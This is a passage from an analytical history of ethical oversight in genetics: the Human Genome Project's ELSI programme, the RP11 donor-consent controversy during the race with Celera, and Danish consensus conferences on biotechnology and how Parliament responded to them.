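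ELSI's founding assumptions excluded the question of whether the project should go ahead at all. Juengst's best evidence that ethics could stop research is the Human Genome Diversity Project, a proposed sequel that would have collected DNA from five hundred isolated indigenous populations. A historian with an ELSI grant warned a planning workshop in March 1993 that people in poorer countries would object. They did, and NIH and the Department of Energy both held back. Juengst called this ethics putting "the brakes on a juggernaut". But the protests explain the agencies' caution at least as well as the workshop warning does. Outside scientists had proposed the sequel and the agencies had not yet committed to it, so NIH did not have to slow any work already under way.

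The group had no say over money either. Watson suggested that ELSI's share might reach 10 per cent by 1996, but in 1993 Congress set a legal minimum of 5 per cent, and the programme has stayed close to that since. When critics complained in 1993 that ELSI had spent over $10 million with little to show for it, Juengst pointed out that one genome scientist, Eric Lander, had received as much that year alone.

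Patenting was different because the group could have taken it up. In the early 1990s NIH tried to patent gene fragments whose function nobody yet knew. Watson opposed this, and his quarrel with NIH's director, Bernadine Healy, contributed to his resignation. The group played no part in this dispute, the project's first big public controversy. Its 1990 list of grant topics included commercial and property questions, but they were not among its policy priorities. Robert Cook-Deegan, one of the members, told Hanna that the group had assumed other staff at the genome centre were dealing with them. By the time of her study the programme had made one directly relevant grant, of $100,000 in 1992, and Congress gave the subject to the Office of Technology Assessment instead.

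ELSI scholars eventually studied patents, at a centre the programme funded at Duke University in 2004. Dolan and colleagues report that ELSI findings contributed to a federal advisory committee's report, which became part of the evidence when the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 against Myriad Genetics, a company that held patents on breast cancer genes. But other people brought that lawsuit, and the ruling came more than twenty years after the dispute at NIH.

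### Hanna's criticism and Juengst's reply

Hanna asked whether the programme was a missed opportunity. She objected that the group lacked authority and had no way to get its findings to lawmakers. Grantees wrote for academic journals, and the group's meetings were open but not advertised. It also had no regular publication in which to explain its conclusions. She thought peer review of grants was a poor way to choose a policy agenda, because only people trained to write grant applications could influence it. The first grants, totalling nearly $900,000, went to eight principal investigators, all white men.

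She objected to the group's narrow membership on grounds of fairness, and also argued that it explained the group's narrow agenda. The seven specialists had concentrated on privacy, safety and fairness, which she described as a civil liberties view of the subject, and had neglected commerce and conflicts of interest. The group worked on insurance with no insurers, employers or consumers among its members. A House committee had reached a similar conclusion in April 1992, when it found that the programme had no process for presenting recommendations to Congress and asked for a formal advisory commission.

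Juengst found the complaint about routes to policy "quite mysterious". He replied that the group had used a different route for each audience. It could reach doctors through clinical trials and an Institute of Medicine study, the White House through the insurance report, the employment commission by letter and companies through the press. He also had recent grounds for distrusting commissions. Congress had created a Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee in 1985, but it closed without issuing a report because the members of Congress who oversaw it could not agree about abortion. NIH's panels on fetal tissue and embryo research had also been frustrated.

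Hanna and Juengst largely agreed on the facts. Hanna praised the cystic fibrosis trials for bringing psychological effects into clinical research, and she welcomed the work on family studies. Juengst conceded that the Working Group "does no work itself" and gave the credit to grantees, which was his argument for the "un-commission". He was right that informal routes could work, as the disability and family cases show. But both cases depended on an office with legal authority that was willing to listen, which took three years in the disability case, and the group had no power to make it listen. Hanna's point about membership also holds up well, since patients' representatives, who had been asking for seats, helped raise the one problem inside the laboratories that led to a new federal standard by 1993.

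### Enlargement, resignation and replacement

Francis Collins presented the group with his plan for a more conventional commission in December 1993, the year he took over the genome centre. He hired two professional staff for it and paid them from the budget for his own new laboratories, although some people had suggested cutting ELSI grants instead. By the end of 1994 the group had added clinicians, more genome scientists and representatives of what Juengst calls "lay constituencies", and a new mission statement authorised it to propose policy options. Juengst complained that staff now had to defend historical and philosophical grants at greater length, even after reviewers had approved them, and that plans for training new scholars had stalled.

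The group came close to being a mixed body only after this enlargement, and it left almost no record of what the new members did. They came as representatives, which makes them more like stakeholders than lay members. The main product of the period was a task force on the safety of commercial genetic tests, which published its final report in September 1997, according to *The ELSI Working Group* from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). The genome centre took that name in the same year.

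The group now had more members and staff, but it soon discovered the limits of its independence. In 1994 *The Bell Curve*, a bestseller about race, class and intelligence, revived old claims about inherited differences between races. The members wanted to publish a statement on the book's errors and spend money on the social implications of research into genes and behaviour. Karabin and colleagues recount how Collins and his staff held up the statement and vetoed a planned anthology, on the grounds that the Human Genome Project had nothing to do with race or behaviour. The project was indeed mapping genes and not studying intelligence, but this argument let its director decide what counted as one of its implications.

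Lori Andrews, a law professor who had succeeded Wexler as chair in 1995, resigned in protest in February 1996. She accused the genome centre of interfering with the group's budget and public statements. She also said that Collins had "begun to stack" the group by adding a genome scientist as a voting member without a nomination or a vote. Collins denied stopping anyone from expressing an opinion but said there had to be "some limits to its autonomy because it is not a free-standing commission". The sociologist Troy Duster, who stood in as chair, wanted the group to be independent of the genome centre. He called the split of 95 per cent for mapping and 5 per cent for social consequences absurd, and asked, "What about 50:50?"

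Andrews later recalled hearing Watson say, at a meeting on genetics policy, that he had wanted "a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done". If he meant it, the sceptics were right about his motives. But Andrews had fallen out with the programme, and Watson liked to provoke. His push for the cystic fibrosis trials also suggests that he did want the group to get things done.

Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy appointed a committee to evaluate the programme on 30 April 1996, less than three months after Andrews left. Its eleven members were nine academics, the president of the Institute of Medicine and the head of a state association for biomedical research. NHGRI's *Report on the Joint NIH/DOE Committee* (1996), dated December, makes many of the critics' points. The evaluators found the group's remit too broad for any single body and noted serious concerns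 about its resources and independence, conflicts with policy work inside NHGRI, and staff who did not share essential information. They thought it odd to make national policy on health insurance from within agencies whose job was to sequence genes. They also noted that the task force on genetic testing was a subcommittee of a subcommittee of an advisory council at NIH, and held the same position at the Department of Energy.

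The evaluators recommended splitting the work. A small committee would oversee ELSI grants, NIH would coordinate ethics across its institutes, and a new advisory committee in the office of the health secretary would deal with public policy. The grants committee was to have no more than twelve people, "appointed for their expertise rather than as representatives of particular constituencies", along with some public members. The policy committee was to include all interested parties, including the concerned public. The evaluators therefore kept outside voices but moved them away from the body that advised on research and towards the one that advised on its consequences.

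The remaining members of the Working Group resigned. NHGRI's advisory council endorsed the plan in February 1997, and in July the two agencies set up the ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group under the ethicist LeRoy Walters. This group analysed the grants, helped write the ELSI part of the next five-year plan and finished its work in 2000. The health secretary chartered an advisory committee on genetic testing in June 1998, and a broader successor lasted until 2011.

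Dolan and colleagues leave open whether Collins used the evaluation to get rid of a group with its own agenda or the evaluation moved the group's policy work to better-placed bodies. Karabin and colleagues quote an interviewee who said that the centre's leaders wanted control of the legislative agenda and "managed to kill the working group". Boyer and McEwen, who worked for the programme, describe the evaluation as part of routine planning. The timing makes that hard to accept, and Andrews suspected that the evaluation committee was there to look into her resignation. But a director who only wanted to silence the group is unlikely to have welcomed a report that confirmed several of her complaints and proposed a more senior committee outside his control. Whatever Collins intended, the advisers who remained inside the funder lost their policy role and kept only their role in grants.

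### The programme since 1997

Later advisers accepted the smaller role. The ELSI Research Advisors took over in 2000, according to NHGRI's *Division of Genomics and Society Planning and Evaluation Archives*. Their *Report to the National Advisory Council for Human Genome Research* (2005) said that a grants programme inside the government was "statutorily" unable to present policy recommendations effectively, much as the House committee had found in 1992. It also showed that about 41 per cent of ELSI's 2004 budget of roughly $18.5 million went to the use of genetic risk information in health care. Another $74,250, or 0.4 per cent, went to research on the ethical boundaries of genetic research, the heading closest to the question of what scientists should not do.

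Assessments of this later period differ sharply. Karabin and colleagues argue that NIH increasingly placed ethics researchers inside large genetic studies and fixed their questions in advance. Their main example is a $30 million study, run from 2000 to 2006, of screening for hereditary haemochromatosis, a disorder in which the body stores too much iron. The 1998 call for proposals specified what the ELSI researchers would measure, such as whether people found screening acceptable and whether they had experienced discrimination. It left out people who might decline screening and gave the researchers no opening to ask whether the study should proceed. The researchers still had some effect on medical practice, as medical bodies advised against screening the general population, partly because of unresolved concerns about cost, insurance and psychological harm.

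Boyer and McEwen's best example is the HapMap Project, an international survey of human genetic variation that began soon after 2001. The ELSI programme had already funded a network of scholars on race and group differences, and these scholars helped decide which populations to include and how to name them. They also insisted on consulting each community before anyone collected samples, which took a long time and frustrated some of the geneticists. Because NIH attached burdensome conditions to its own research, HapMap is better evidence than anything the Working Group did that ethics funding can change the agency that provides it. The scholars cannot take all the credit, since the Diversity Project's troubles had given NIH a strong reason to be careful, but they did much to shape the consultations.

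Dolan and colleagues, who are ELSI researchers, conclude that agencies outside NIH should make national science policy. They would not require ELSI grants to show a direct effect on policy, but they want NIH to say clearly who is responsible for turning the research into something policymakers can use. They also suspect that NHGRI may give low priority to studies with no clinical use.

The programme's spending rose from $1.57 million in 1990 to $23.53 million in fiscal year 2023, according to NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). In May 2026, staff at NHGRI (2026) proposed renewing the 2025 grant calls with only minor wording changes, and in June NHGRI (2026) forecast the next round for fiscal year 2028.

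In May, NHGRI's *GSWG Council Update* (2026) reported the views of the current advisory body, the Genomics and Society Working Group. Its members wanted NIH to define its terms so that researchers could tell what fitted the administration's priorities, especially in research on health disparities, where institutions were making different guesses. They also thought it imperative for NHGRI to tell researchers that it still valued ELSI research and still had money for it.

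## The donor promise and the sequencing race, 1996 to 1998

The 1996 advice on DNA donors is a good test of whether an ethical commitment survives competition, because it slowed the laboratories and, less than two years later, a company set out to sequence the genome before them. The commitment was to make the first human genome sequence a patchwork of several people's DNA, but about three-quarters of the draft published in 2001 came from one man.

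### Why the donor mattered

To read a genome, the project's scientists first cut a person's DNA, about 3 billion pairs of chemical letters, into fragments of 100,000 to 200,000 pairs. They put each fragment into a bacterium, which copied it as it reproduced. This collection of fragments, called a clone library, let laboratories around the world work on identical copies of one person's DNA. Because the project published everything it read, the donor of a heavily used library would have much of their genome in a public database. Anyone with another sample of that person's DNA could match it to the published sequence and look up the donor's inherited risks of disease, some of which the donor's relatives would share.

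For years scientists assumed that the DNA would come from too many people for the donors' identities to matter. In *Whose genome is it, anyway?* (1996), a news article in *Science*, a government scientist said that colleagues chuckled when outsiders asked the question in the title. That year scientists discovered that almost all the DNA ready for sequencing came from four donors, three men and a woman. At least two apparently never knew that their sequences would become public, and one of those two had died, according to the National Research Council's *Handling Genetic Data in the Laboratory* (1998). Shirley Tilghman of Princeton University, who served on the council that dealt with the problem, worried that an insurer might identify a donor and refuse to cover him.

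The fullest account of what followed is *Haunting the Human Genome Project*, which the online science magazine Undark based on interviews and more than 100 archived documents. The records suggest that the dead donor was a 19-year-old who died by suicide, and whose family gave the body to science without specifically agreeing to this use. Another donor was Pieter de Jong, who built several of the libraries. In 1993 he and a visiting colleague gave their own blood because de Jong was in a hurry to apply for grants.

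### The 1996 guidance

On 17 August 1996 Francis Collins and Aristides Patrinos, his counterpart at the Department of Energy, signed the *NCHGR-DOE Guidance on Human Subjects Issues in Large-Scale DNA Sequencing*. They wanted the first complete sequence to come from several donors. Scientists were not to know who the donors were, and donors were not to be able to confirm that a published sequence was theirs. Laboratories should not recruit their own staff as donors, because staff might feel pressure to volunteer and choosing them might look elitist. An institutional review board (IRB) had to approve each new DNA library before work began. Laboratories could keep using old libraries if an IRB and the funding agency agreed and any donors they could still reach gave fresh consent. New libraries were to arrive quickly enough that the old ones would supply only a small share of the sequence.

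Collins and Patrinos saw "no scientific reason" for the whole sequence to come from one individual. They warned that having very few donors would increase the risk of exposure, and argued that people would be less curious about the donors of a sequence that combined DNA from several people. However, they set no limit on any one person's share.

Project leaders wanted to protect donors, but they were also afraid that a donor would go to the press. Melvin Simon, who ran the cloning work at the California Institute of Technology, believed that a donor could claim ownership of the sequence whatever waiver they had signed, and that only a true patchwork of different donors' DNA would make this very difficult.

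The ELSI programme deserves some of the credit. Boyer and McEwen write in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* that the scientists at first saw no great problem in relying on one person's DNA, since the sample carried no name. People in the ELSI community objected that the donor and the donor's family would be at risk if the name ever came out. Boyer and McEwen call the agencies' guidance the first direct contribution of the programme's bioethics expertise to researchers' daily work. The Working Group's contribution is harder to identify. It issued guidelines on informed consent for large-scale sequencing in the same year, but a timeline in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Genome Program Report* (1997) lists them separately from the agencies' guidance. None of these accounts attributes any clause of the agencies' text to the group or to a lay member.

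The rule made the laboratories recruit new donors and build new libraries, but sequencing would have gone ahead without it. Federal law already required consent and IRB review, so the agencies would probably have insisted on both even without ELSI. The law did not cover how many people a published genome should come from, which was the point the ELSI community had pressed.

### Ten per cent

The project commissioned new libraries from de Jong's laboratory at the Roswell Park Cancer Institute in Buffalo, New York, and the institute's IRB approved the plan in February 1997. De Jong advertised in the local newspaper that March. He told the National Research Council that five or six hundred people volunteered, and that his team took the first ten men and ten women whom genetic counsellors cleared. Staff paid them in cash to avoid a paper trail, labelled the blood samples with numbers instead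 of names and sealed the signed consent forms in envelopes. De Jong then chose one man's sample and one woman's at random.

According to the consent form, the sequence would come from "a large number of people". If the laboratory made a library from a volunteer's blood, the form read, "we expect that no more than 10%" of the sequence would be that volunteer's. De Jong used that figure because he understood the project would combine ten new libraries.

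The 1996 guidance required the funding agency to approve such forms before anyone recruited donors, so officials should have seen this sentence by early 1997. In July of that year, health department officials did object to another clause, in which donors gave up any claim to profits, because federal rules forbid consent forms that waive legal rights. De Jong's team had removed that clause by August, but the man whose DNA the project came to depend on had probably already signed.

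His library, RP11, began reaching other laboratories that August. It was a good one, with large fragments that covered almost the whole genome.

### Celera and the consent form

In May 1998 Craig Venter, whose institute had done pilot work for the project, launched a rival company, Celera Genomics. He soon promised a human genome by 2001, when the public project was aiming for 2005, and Celera planned to sell its data. The announcement surprised the public project, according to Guyer, Wetterstrand and Peterson, three officials of the genome institute, in *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project*. Over the summer each public sequencing centre tried both its own method and the company's on a stretch of DNA. Most of the scientists involved concluded that a rougher draft was worth having early. The project's new plan promised a working draft by 2001 and a finished sequence by 2003.

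By September the leaders expected to take 60 to 90 per cent of the sequence from a single library, and they wanted to use RP11. On 20 September Collins emailed Guyer, Peterson and other colleagues that the consent form made him uneasy. He wrote that the 1996 guidance set no ceiling and that the word "expect" did not strictly forbid going above 10 per cent, "but how far can we push this?" Nobody knew which of the ten men was the RP11 donor, so to get new consent the project would have had to ask all ten and hope that none objected.

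### The vote at Roswell Park

An IRB has the binding power that the ELSI Working Group lacked. It can stop a study that has already started, and the institution's officials cannot approve research it has rejected. Federal regulations require at least five members, including at least one who works mainly outside science and at least one who has no other tie to the institution, though the same person can meet both requirements. A full meeting cannot approve research unless a non-scientist is present. Most IRBs are therefore mixed bodies, but the rules do not guarantee a lay member in the strict sense, because a lawyer counts as a non-scientist and a doctor from another hospital can serve as the outside member.

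A few days before the board met, Collins joined a conference call with the board's chair Harold Douglass, de Jong and staff from both institutions. According to a participant's handwritten notes, Collins said that a 10 per cent limit would devastate the project's momentum. Douglass warned that the board would ask why the work needed a fast track, and Collins replied that finding genes sooner would help people understand disease. Collins told Undark that the notes seemed correct, though he would not have used their wording.

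The board then considered whether to contact all ten men and ask them to sign a form that said "up to" 60 to 90 per cent. On 27 October it voted unanimously not to. LoTempio, Donohue and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics choices during the Human Genome Project reflected their policy world*, summarise its reasons:

1. The form had promised several donors, and there were several.
2. The 10 per cent was an expectation and not a guarantee.
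3. Any one person's share would change as the project added more donors.
4. The men had agreed to the creation of cell lines, which the board took as consent to sequence all of their DNA.
5. The risk of someone identifying a donor was not much higher at 60 or 90 per cent than at 10.

The board also thought that a search through telephone directories or newspapers might reach the wrong people, including relatives, and expose the donors. It held that stopping work on RP11 would itself be unethical because it would cause an "unwarranted delay".

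Two of the project's promises now conflicted. Collins and Patrinos had intended two-way confidentiality to rule out any later contact with donors, so the confidentiality that protected the men became the main argument against telling them the plan had changed. But the project could have kept both promises by limiting its use of RP11 until other libraries were ready. The board, which was asked about contacting donors, addressed this alternative only in its remark about delay.

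Little is known about the lay members. The published accounts name only Douglass, who declined to comment, and Roswell Park would not discuss what it called a confidential meeting. If the board followed the federal rules, at least one non-scientist attended, and since the vote was unanimous, that person did not oppose the scientists. Nearly three years later, a federal regulator, the Office for Human Research Protections (2001), found that the same board had reviewed "only minimal information" about safeguards for vulnerable subjects in an unrelated study that used blood from the institute's staff. This finding is a weak reason to doubt that the board examined the donors' interests closely in 1998.

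### Two accounts of the motive

Collins and Eric Green, who directed the genome institute when Undark interviewed them, say the project relied on one library mainly for technical reasons. People's genomes differ in structure, and long stretches present in one person can be missing in another, so joining ten people's fragments would have been more likely to produce errors. RP11 was also further along than any other new library. Collins says everyone was aware of Celera, but that it was "not the driving factor at all" in the hurry. He attributes the hurry to the benefits for health.

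Robert Waterston, who headed one of the main sequencing centres, remembers it differently. He says blending libraries was a minor problem, limited to certain regions of the genome, and the main problem was time because no second library was ready. Two of his former colleagues, Marco Marra and John McPherson, also blame the shortage of libraries. Patrinos, who had signed the guidance with Collins, said, "We were panicking," and de Jong thinks the reason was mostly that the leaders "didn't want to lose the race".

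The second account fits the documents from the time better. The technical argument explains why the project gave up on ten libraries, but not why it could not wait for a second or third. In 1996 Collins had seen no scientific need for a single donor. Guyer, Wetterstrand and Peterson call the perceived competition "significantly media-driven", yet in September 1998 Peterson reported that Eric Lander, who led another of the main centres, had telephoned "in a very depressed mood" about Venter. Collins may still have been sincere about health, since a faster sequence would help patients as well as beat Celera. Without a rival, the project might still have drifted towards fewer libraries, but with a 2005 deadline it would have had time to build more. In October 1998 Simon and a colleague told the Department of Energy that they were dropping a second new library because they had heard there was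 little interest in more.

### Did the project wrong the donor?

Paul Appelbaum, a specialist in medical ethics at Columbia University, thinks a reasonable person would have read the form to mean that the researchers intended to use no more than 10 per cent. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, points out that the figure was a substantial part of the information donors received about confidentiality in the form. He thinks the board should at least have checked whether the ten men were easy to find. Both Appelbaum and Bruce Gordon, who oversees research compliance at the University of Nebraska Medical Center, were uncomfortable with a funder talking directly to an IRB's chair. Collins agrees that the call was unusual but denies putting pressure on the board. In November 1998 Maynard Olson, who ran one of the project's sequencing laboratories, wrote to Collins that he was "deeply distressed"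 to hear the director of a major centre argue that the consent form did not mean what it said.

Misha Angrist of Duke University makes a broader objection in Undark's *The Perverse Legacy of Participation in Human Genomic Research*. He thinks the two-way secrecy was itself a mistake because it kept donors ignorant for their own supposed good. Angrist later published his own genome in a project that let participants weigh the risks for themselves.

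LoTempio and colleagues make the best case for the board. In 1998 people had little legal protection against genetic discrimination, and anonymity was their main defence. The consent conversations lasted about an hour, staff recalled no volunteer questioning the 10 per cent, and some volunteers hoped that the project would use their DNA for the whole sequence. LoTempio and colleagues conclude that the project did not mislead the donors. One of them, the ethicist Jonathan Moreno, had earlier told Undark that the project should have sought new consent, but he had not yet reviewed the documents. But volunteers could be keen to take part without agreeing to supply most of the sequence. LoTempio and colleagues also concede that the board did not address one of the warnings in the 1996 guidance, that people would have more reason to look for a donor who supplied most of the sequence.

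Most of the experts Undark consulted thought RP11 had probably suffered no concrete harm. Identifying him would require a matching sample of his DNA, and anyone who had one could do it easily whether his share was 7 per cent or 70. Since 2008 federal law has also barred employers and health insurers from genetic discrimination. Appelbaum replies that breaking a promise in a signed form can still damage people's trust in research.

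### What was left of the rule in 2001

| The 1996 guidance | The 2001 draft |
|---|---|
| Several donors | Eight named libraries and some unnamed ones, but RP11 supplied just over 74 per cent |
| Two-way confidentiality | Kept for RP11; scientists knew some of the earlier donors |
| No laboratory staff | Kept for RP11; de Jong's own DNA supplied more than 9 per cent through his old libraries |
| IRB approval | Obtained for RP11; Collins and Green could not confirm it for the unnamed libraries |
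| Only small amounts from old libraries | Six of the eight named libraries were old ones, each supplying 1.6 to 4.3 per cent |

The project maintained donor secrecy and IRB review throughout the race, and neither slowed the sequencing much once the RP11 library existed. A patchwork of donors would have slowed it, and the project kept that plan only in the sense that there was more than one donor. The scientists reported RP11's share in a table in their 2001 paper, but did not mention what the consent form had told its donor to expect. Boyer and McEwen argue that the 1996 guidance proved its worth when critics attacked Celera for sequencing mostly Venter's DNA. But the public draft also came mostly from one man, the RP11 donor, and unlike Venter, he did not know that most of the sequence was his.

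The board's vote had no traceable effect on the sequencing. The leaders had already settled on RP11, and the board let them continue without a limit, a condition or a public notice. Because its decision was binding, Collins had to take the question to people outside his institute, who had to give written reasons. But the board heard the case from people who wanted to go ahead, and it counted delay as an ethical harm. In this case, binding power and a required non-scientist member were not enough to protect the original promise.

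Collins and Green say that the decision still does not permit them to tell the donors about the change of plan, and they have never tried to do so. Roswell Park no longer has the consent forms, the only known record of the donors' names.

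## Danish lay panels and the decisions of Parliament

Nobody outside the Roswell Park board knows what its non-scientists thought, because it met in private. The Danish panels lacked that board's binding power, but they reported in public, and the Parliament they advised printed its motions, committee reports and bills. Readers can therefore follow a panel's advice into the legislature or see where it stopped. The Danish Board of Technology ran more than 20 consensus conferences between 1987 and 2011, by Participedia's count, and five of them, held between 1987 and 1999, dealt with biotechnology.

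| Conference | What Parliament or ministers did next | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gene technology in industry and agriculture, 1987 | Parliament kept animal gene technology out of a research programme | Shaped the terms, on thin evidence |
| Mapping the human genome, November 1989 | Parliament ordered a ban on genetic tests in 1991 and limited employers' use of health information in 1996 | Changed the decision |
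| Technological animals, November 1992 | No decision linked to the panel | No traceable effect |
| Gene therapy, September 1995 | No decision linked to the panel | No traceable effect |
| Genetically modified food, March 1999 | Ministers joined four other governments in holding up new approvals | No traceable effect |

### Animals and the research programme

After the 1987 conference, Parliament decided not to fund animal gene technology in a research programme, one of the two best-known effects attributed to the Board. If the panel caused that decision, a few lay people changed the direction of research, which the ELSI Working Group never did.

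A sceptic can reply that Denmark had turned cautious before any panel met. In the summer of 1986, Parliament banned the release of genetically engineered organisms into the environment unless the environment minister approved a special case. Firms also needed the minister's approval to discharge waste water containing such organisms, which in effect held them to the same criteria as heavily polluting industries, according to The Scientist's *Danes Ban Genetic Release*. The interior minister had also asked a committee to design a public system for registering and inspecting gene splicing in research and production (Indenrigsministeriet, *Genteknologi og sikkerhed*).

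But the 1986 law restricted what firms could release or discharge, not research and development, so ministers were still free to pay scientists to modify animals in a laboratory. The law alone therefore cannot explain why the research programme excluded animals. It does show that a majority in Parliament was already wary of the technology, and those members might have objected to funding modified animals whatever a panel told them.

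The draft of the programme from before the conference would settle this. If it included animals, there is a good case that the panel influenced the decision. The usual retelling leaves the draft out. The programme went ahead, so the panel can at most have shaped its terms, and even that conclusion is provisional. A second story from these years has the same gap. After a 1989 conference on irradiating food, Parliament adopted a policy against the practice, except for dry spices, and Denmark has kept to it. The order of events is right, but the story omits what ministers had intended beforehand.

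### Genetic tests for job applicants

The other celebrated effect concerns employment. Parliament did not ban blood tests of job applicants in 1992, though Heierbacher writes that it did. She attributes the ban partly to a conference that revealed a strong view among citizens that employers should never require such tests. Parliament's actual response took longer, and the evidence that the panel contributed to it is better than the popular version suggests.

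The Board and the Research Committee of the Danish Parliament (Folketinget) organised the conference, which met from 1 to 3 November 1989 at Christiansborg, the seat of Parliament. The panel's report ran to 32 pages (Teknologinævnet, *Consensus Conference on the Application of Knowledge*, 1989; Teknologinævnet was the Board's Danish name at the time). On 15 November, Rahbæk Møller, a member of the left-wing Socialist People's Party, tabled a motion on genetic tests (Folketinget, *Skriftlig fremsættelse*, 1989). The motion did not pass in that session, and Rahbæk Møller and three party colleagues tabled it again in January 1991.

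The motion ordered the government to bring in a bill banning genetic tests in hiring and in the sale of pensions and insurance. In their notes to the motion, *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om anvendelse af genetiske test*, Rahbæk Møller, Gyldenkilde and colleagues (1991) wrote that the conference had helped inspire it and that a new report from the Danish Council of Ethics had revived the debate. Companies in the United States and Germany, they wrote, had begun to ask applicants for DNA analyses to weed out people who would do badly in the company's working environment. They argued that an employer who does this picks workers who can survive a bad workplace instead of improving it. The sponsors deliberately left aside the harder questions about testing in pregnancy.

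In the committee that examined the motion, the Social Democrats and the Socialist People's Party supported it. The Conservatives, the Liberals and two smaller parties objected that nobody in Denmark used genetic tests for these purposes or planned to in the near future, and that too little was known to justify a ban. The Progress Party's member added that a ban would probably drive testing underground. The Social Liberals were also opposed, and the Christian People's Party reserved its position (Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om anvendelse af genetiske test* (1991)). A week later, on 25 April 1991, the motion passed with the votes of the Social Democrats, the Socialist People's Party and the Christian People's Party. The Conservatives and Liberals were in government, so Parliament had ordered ministers to propose a law that their own parties had opposed.

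The ministers complied slowly. They introduced a bill in April 1992, too late for Parliament to finish it before the summer, and reintroduced it that October as Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om forbud mod anvendelse af genetiske tests ved ansættelser* (1992). The popular version probably takes its date from this bill. The bill defined a genetic test as a DNA analysis, not a blood test as such, and barred employers from requiring or using one, both at hiring and later. A worker dismissed over a test, or for refusing one, could claim up to 39 weeks' pay. The minister could make exceptions for workplace safety and for jobs such as driver or pilot, where an illness might endanger others. The ban was complete for insurers and pension funds, although the insurance industry had told the government that no Danish company used DNA analyses or planned to.

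The bill met two sound objections. The first came from bodies that sympathised with its aim. LO, the main trade union confederation, feared that a ban would conflict with workplace safety law, since a test can help protect workers by showing that they are unusually vulnerable to some chemical. The Working Environment Council declined to support the draft, partly for that reason. The second objection, raised at a parliamentary hearing in May 1993, was that there is no clear line between gene test results, other information about inherited traits, and ordinary health information, so an employer who may not order a DNA test can still ask what an applicant's parents died of.

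By then a new government had taken office. Rahbæk Møller (1993), in *Skriftlig fremsættelse*, had called the earlier government's bill seriously deficient and proposed a rival bill covering any method of finding out a person's inherited risks, including family history. That September Parliament's labour market committee concluded that banning only one method made little sense, and decided that insurance needed a separate solution.

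The labour ministry had meanwhile given the drafting to a committee called Gentestudvalget, the gene test committee. Its members came from ministries, public agencies, employers' associations, unions, hospitals and the Council of Ethics, and included a legal scholar but no lay members. It met fifteen times and reported in May 1994, with the employers dissenting. Nielsen, who was on the employers' side, objected in *Ingen spørgsmål om helbred* that Parliament was using unclear concepts to regulate a future it could not see, and called the result grotesque.

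The committee dealt with the boundary problem by proposing to regulate the purpose of an employer's question instead of the technique used to answer it. Under the government's 1995 bill, which built on the committee's draft, an employer could ask about an illness or symptoms that would significantly affect the worker's ability to do the job. An employer could not seek information about the worker's risk of future illness, whether through a DNA test, a blood sample or a conversation (Folketinget's *Forslag til lov om brug af helbredsoplysninger m.v. på arbejdsmarkedet* (1995)). The bill made exceptions for workplace safety. It became law on 24 April 1996, almost five years after the resolution, and took effect that July. The Act still governs what Danish employers may ask about illness.

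The evidence suggests that the panel had some influence on the resolution. Its sponsors named the conference as an inspiration and tabled their first version within two weeks of it. The governing parties did not want a ban, so the resolution clearly departed from the existing plan. A named person also carried an idea from the panel into lawmaking, a link that claims of indirect influence usually lack.

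A left-wing party might have proposed such a ban even without the conference, and politicians have their own reasons for citing a panel of ordinary citizens. The Council of Ethics report helped the second attempt, and the Social Democrats had gained seats at the general election of December 1990. But both the report and the election came after the first motion, so they explain why the proposal passed in 1991 better than why anyone made it. On balance the conference changed the decision to legislate, but this is a close call and does not apply to the content of the Act, which stakeholders and civil servants worked out.

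The 1992 bill is also the closest Danish example of what opponents of lay steering feared, that public feeling would lead to a technically mistaken law. No matter who first proposed banning the test itself, a DNA-only ban would have missed family histories and might have blocked useful safety checks. Consultation and a hearing caught the mistake before it became law, but delayed the law by about four years.

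### Animals again, gene therapy and food

The argument about animals continued after the 1987 exclusion, and in November 1992 the Board convened a panel on "technological animals". Lars Klüver, who later directed the Board, used the panel to argue for the format as a whole. In *Consensus conferences and technological animals*, Klüver (1998) says that lay people who can make up their minds on their own terms are open-minded, responsible and pragmatic, and do as good a job as an ethicist could. He adds that they have a political credibility no single academic can get. That credibility ought to show up eventually in a statute or a budget, but Klüver's summary of the case mentions neither.

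No later decision has a documented link to the report of the September 1995 conference on gene therapy, although the conference seemed better placed to influence one. Gene therapy treats disease by transferring genetic material into a patient's cells, and doctors had first tried it on people only five years earlier. The Board asked its panel of 11 to judge the technology's prospects and say whether Denmark should allow it at all, and it expected the answer to feed into "upcoming decisions" in Parliament (Danish Board of Technology's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* (1995)). The ministry had already taken up the subject by then, and the health minister had sent Parliament a written statement on gene technology and medical treatment that April (Folketinget's record for the session).

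For the food conference of March 1999 the panel's advice survives in full, and it is unusually concrete. Fourteen citizens questioned thirteen experts, among them people from Greenpeace, the consumer council, the organic farmers' association, public research institutes and a food-ingredients company. The panel did not ask for a ban. Danish Board of Technology's *Documento finale della Conferenza di Consenso sui cibi geneticamente modificati* (1999), an Italian translation of its report, lists what it wanted:

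- a separate risk assessment for every product, with approvals that lapse after at most seven years
- labels stating whether producers had used gene technology at any stage, even if no trace remained in the food
- a fund, paid for by a levy on producers, to compensate for damage
- an ethics council with a part in approvals, and ethical questions given the same weight as technical ones
- patents that last no more than five years, and more public money for independent research

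Several of these were outside the Danish Parliament's power. The panel noted that Denmark followed European Union rules on labelling, which at the time covered only modifications that could be detected in the final product, and it asked for national additions to those rules.

Three months later, in June 1999, Denmark joined France, Italy, Greece and Luxembourg in declaring that they would hold up new approvals until the Union had rules on labelling and traceability. This was fairly close to what the panel wanted, but it is poor evidence of the panel's influence. Four governments that had not heard from a Danish panel made the same declaration on the same day, and the Board had called its conference in response to lasting public scepticism, which ministers could see for themselves. Participedia has no information on whether any of the recommendations entered policy. The verdict is therefore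 "no traceable effect".

### What members of Parliament thought

Joss's survey of the Danish Parliament offers one way to check these verdicts. The figures in circulation are second-hand. Heierbacher attributes them to "a recent European study", probably Joss's. Three-quarters of the members knew about consensus conferences, and about half of those had attended one. Only 13 per cent of those who knew the format thought the conferences sometimes led to parliamentary discussion, debate or initiatives such as laws or guidelines.

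Thirteen per cent of three-quarters is about one member in ten, even though a single debate would have been enough for a yes. Any politeness towards a body that Parliament had founded would have raised the figure. By comparison, more than a third of members had attended a conference, but most of them evidently left without expecting anything to happen.

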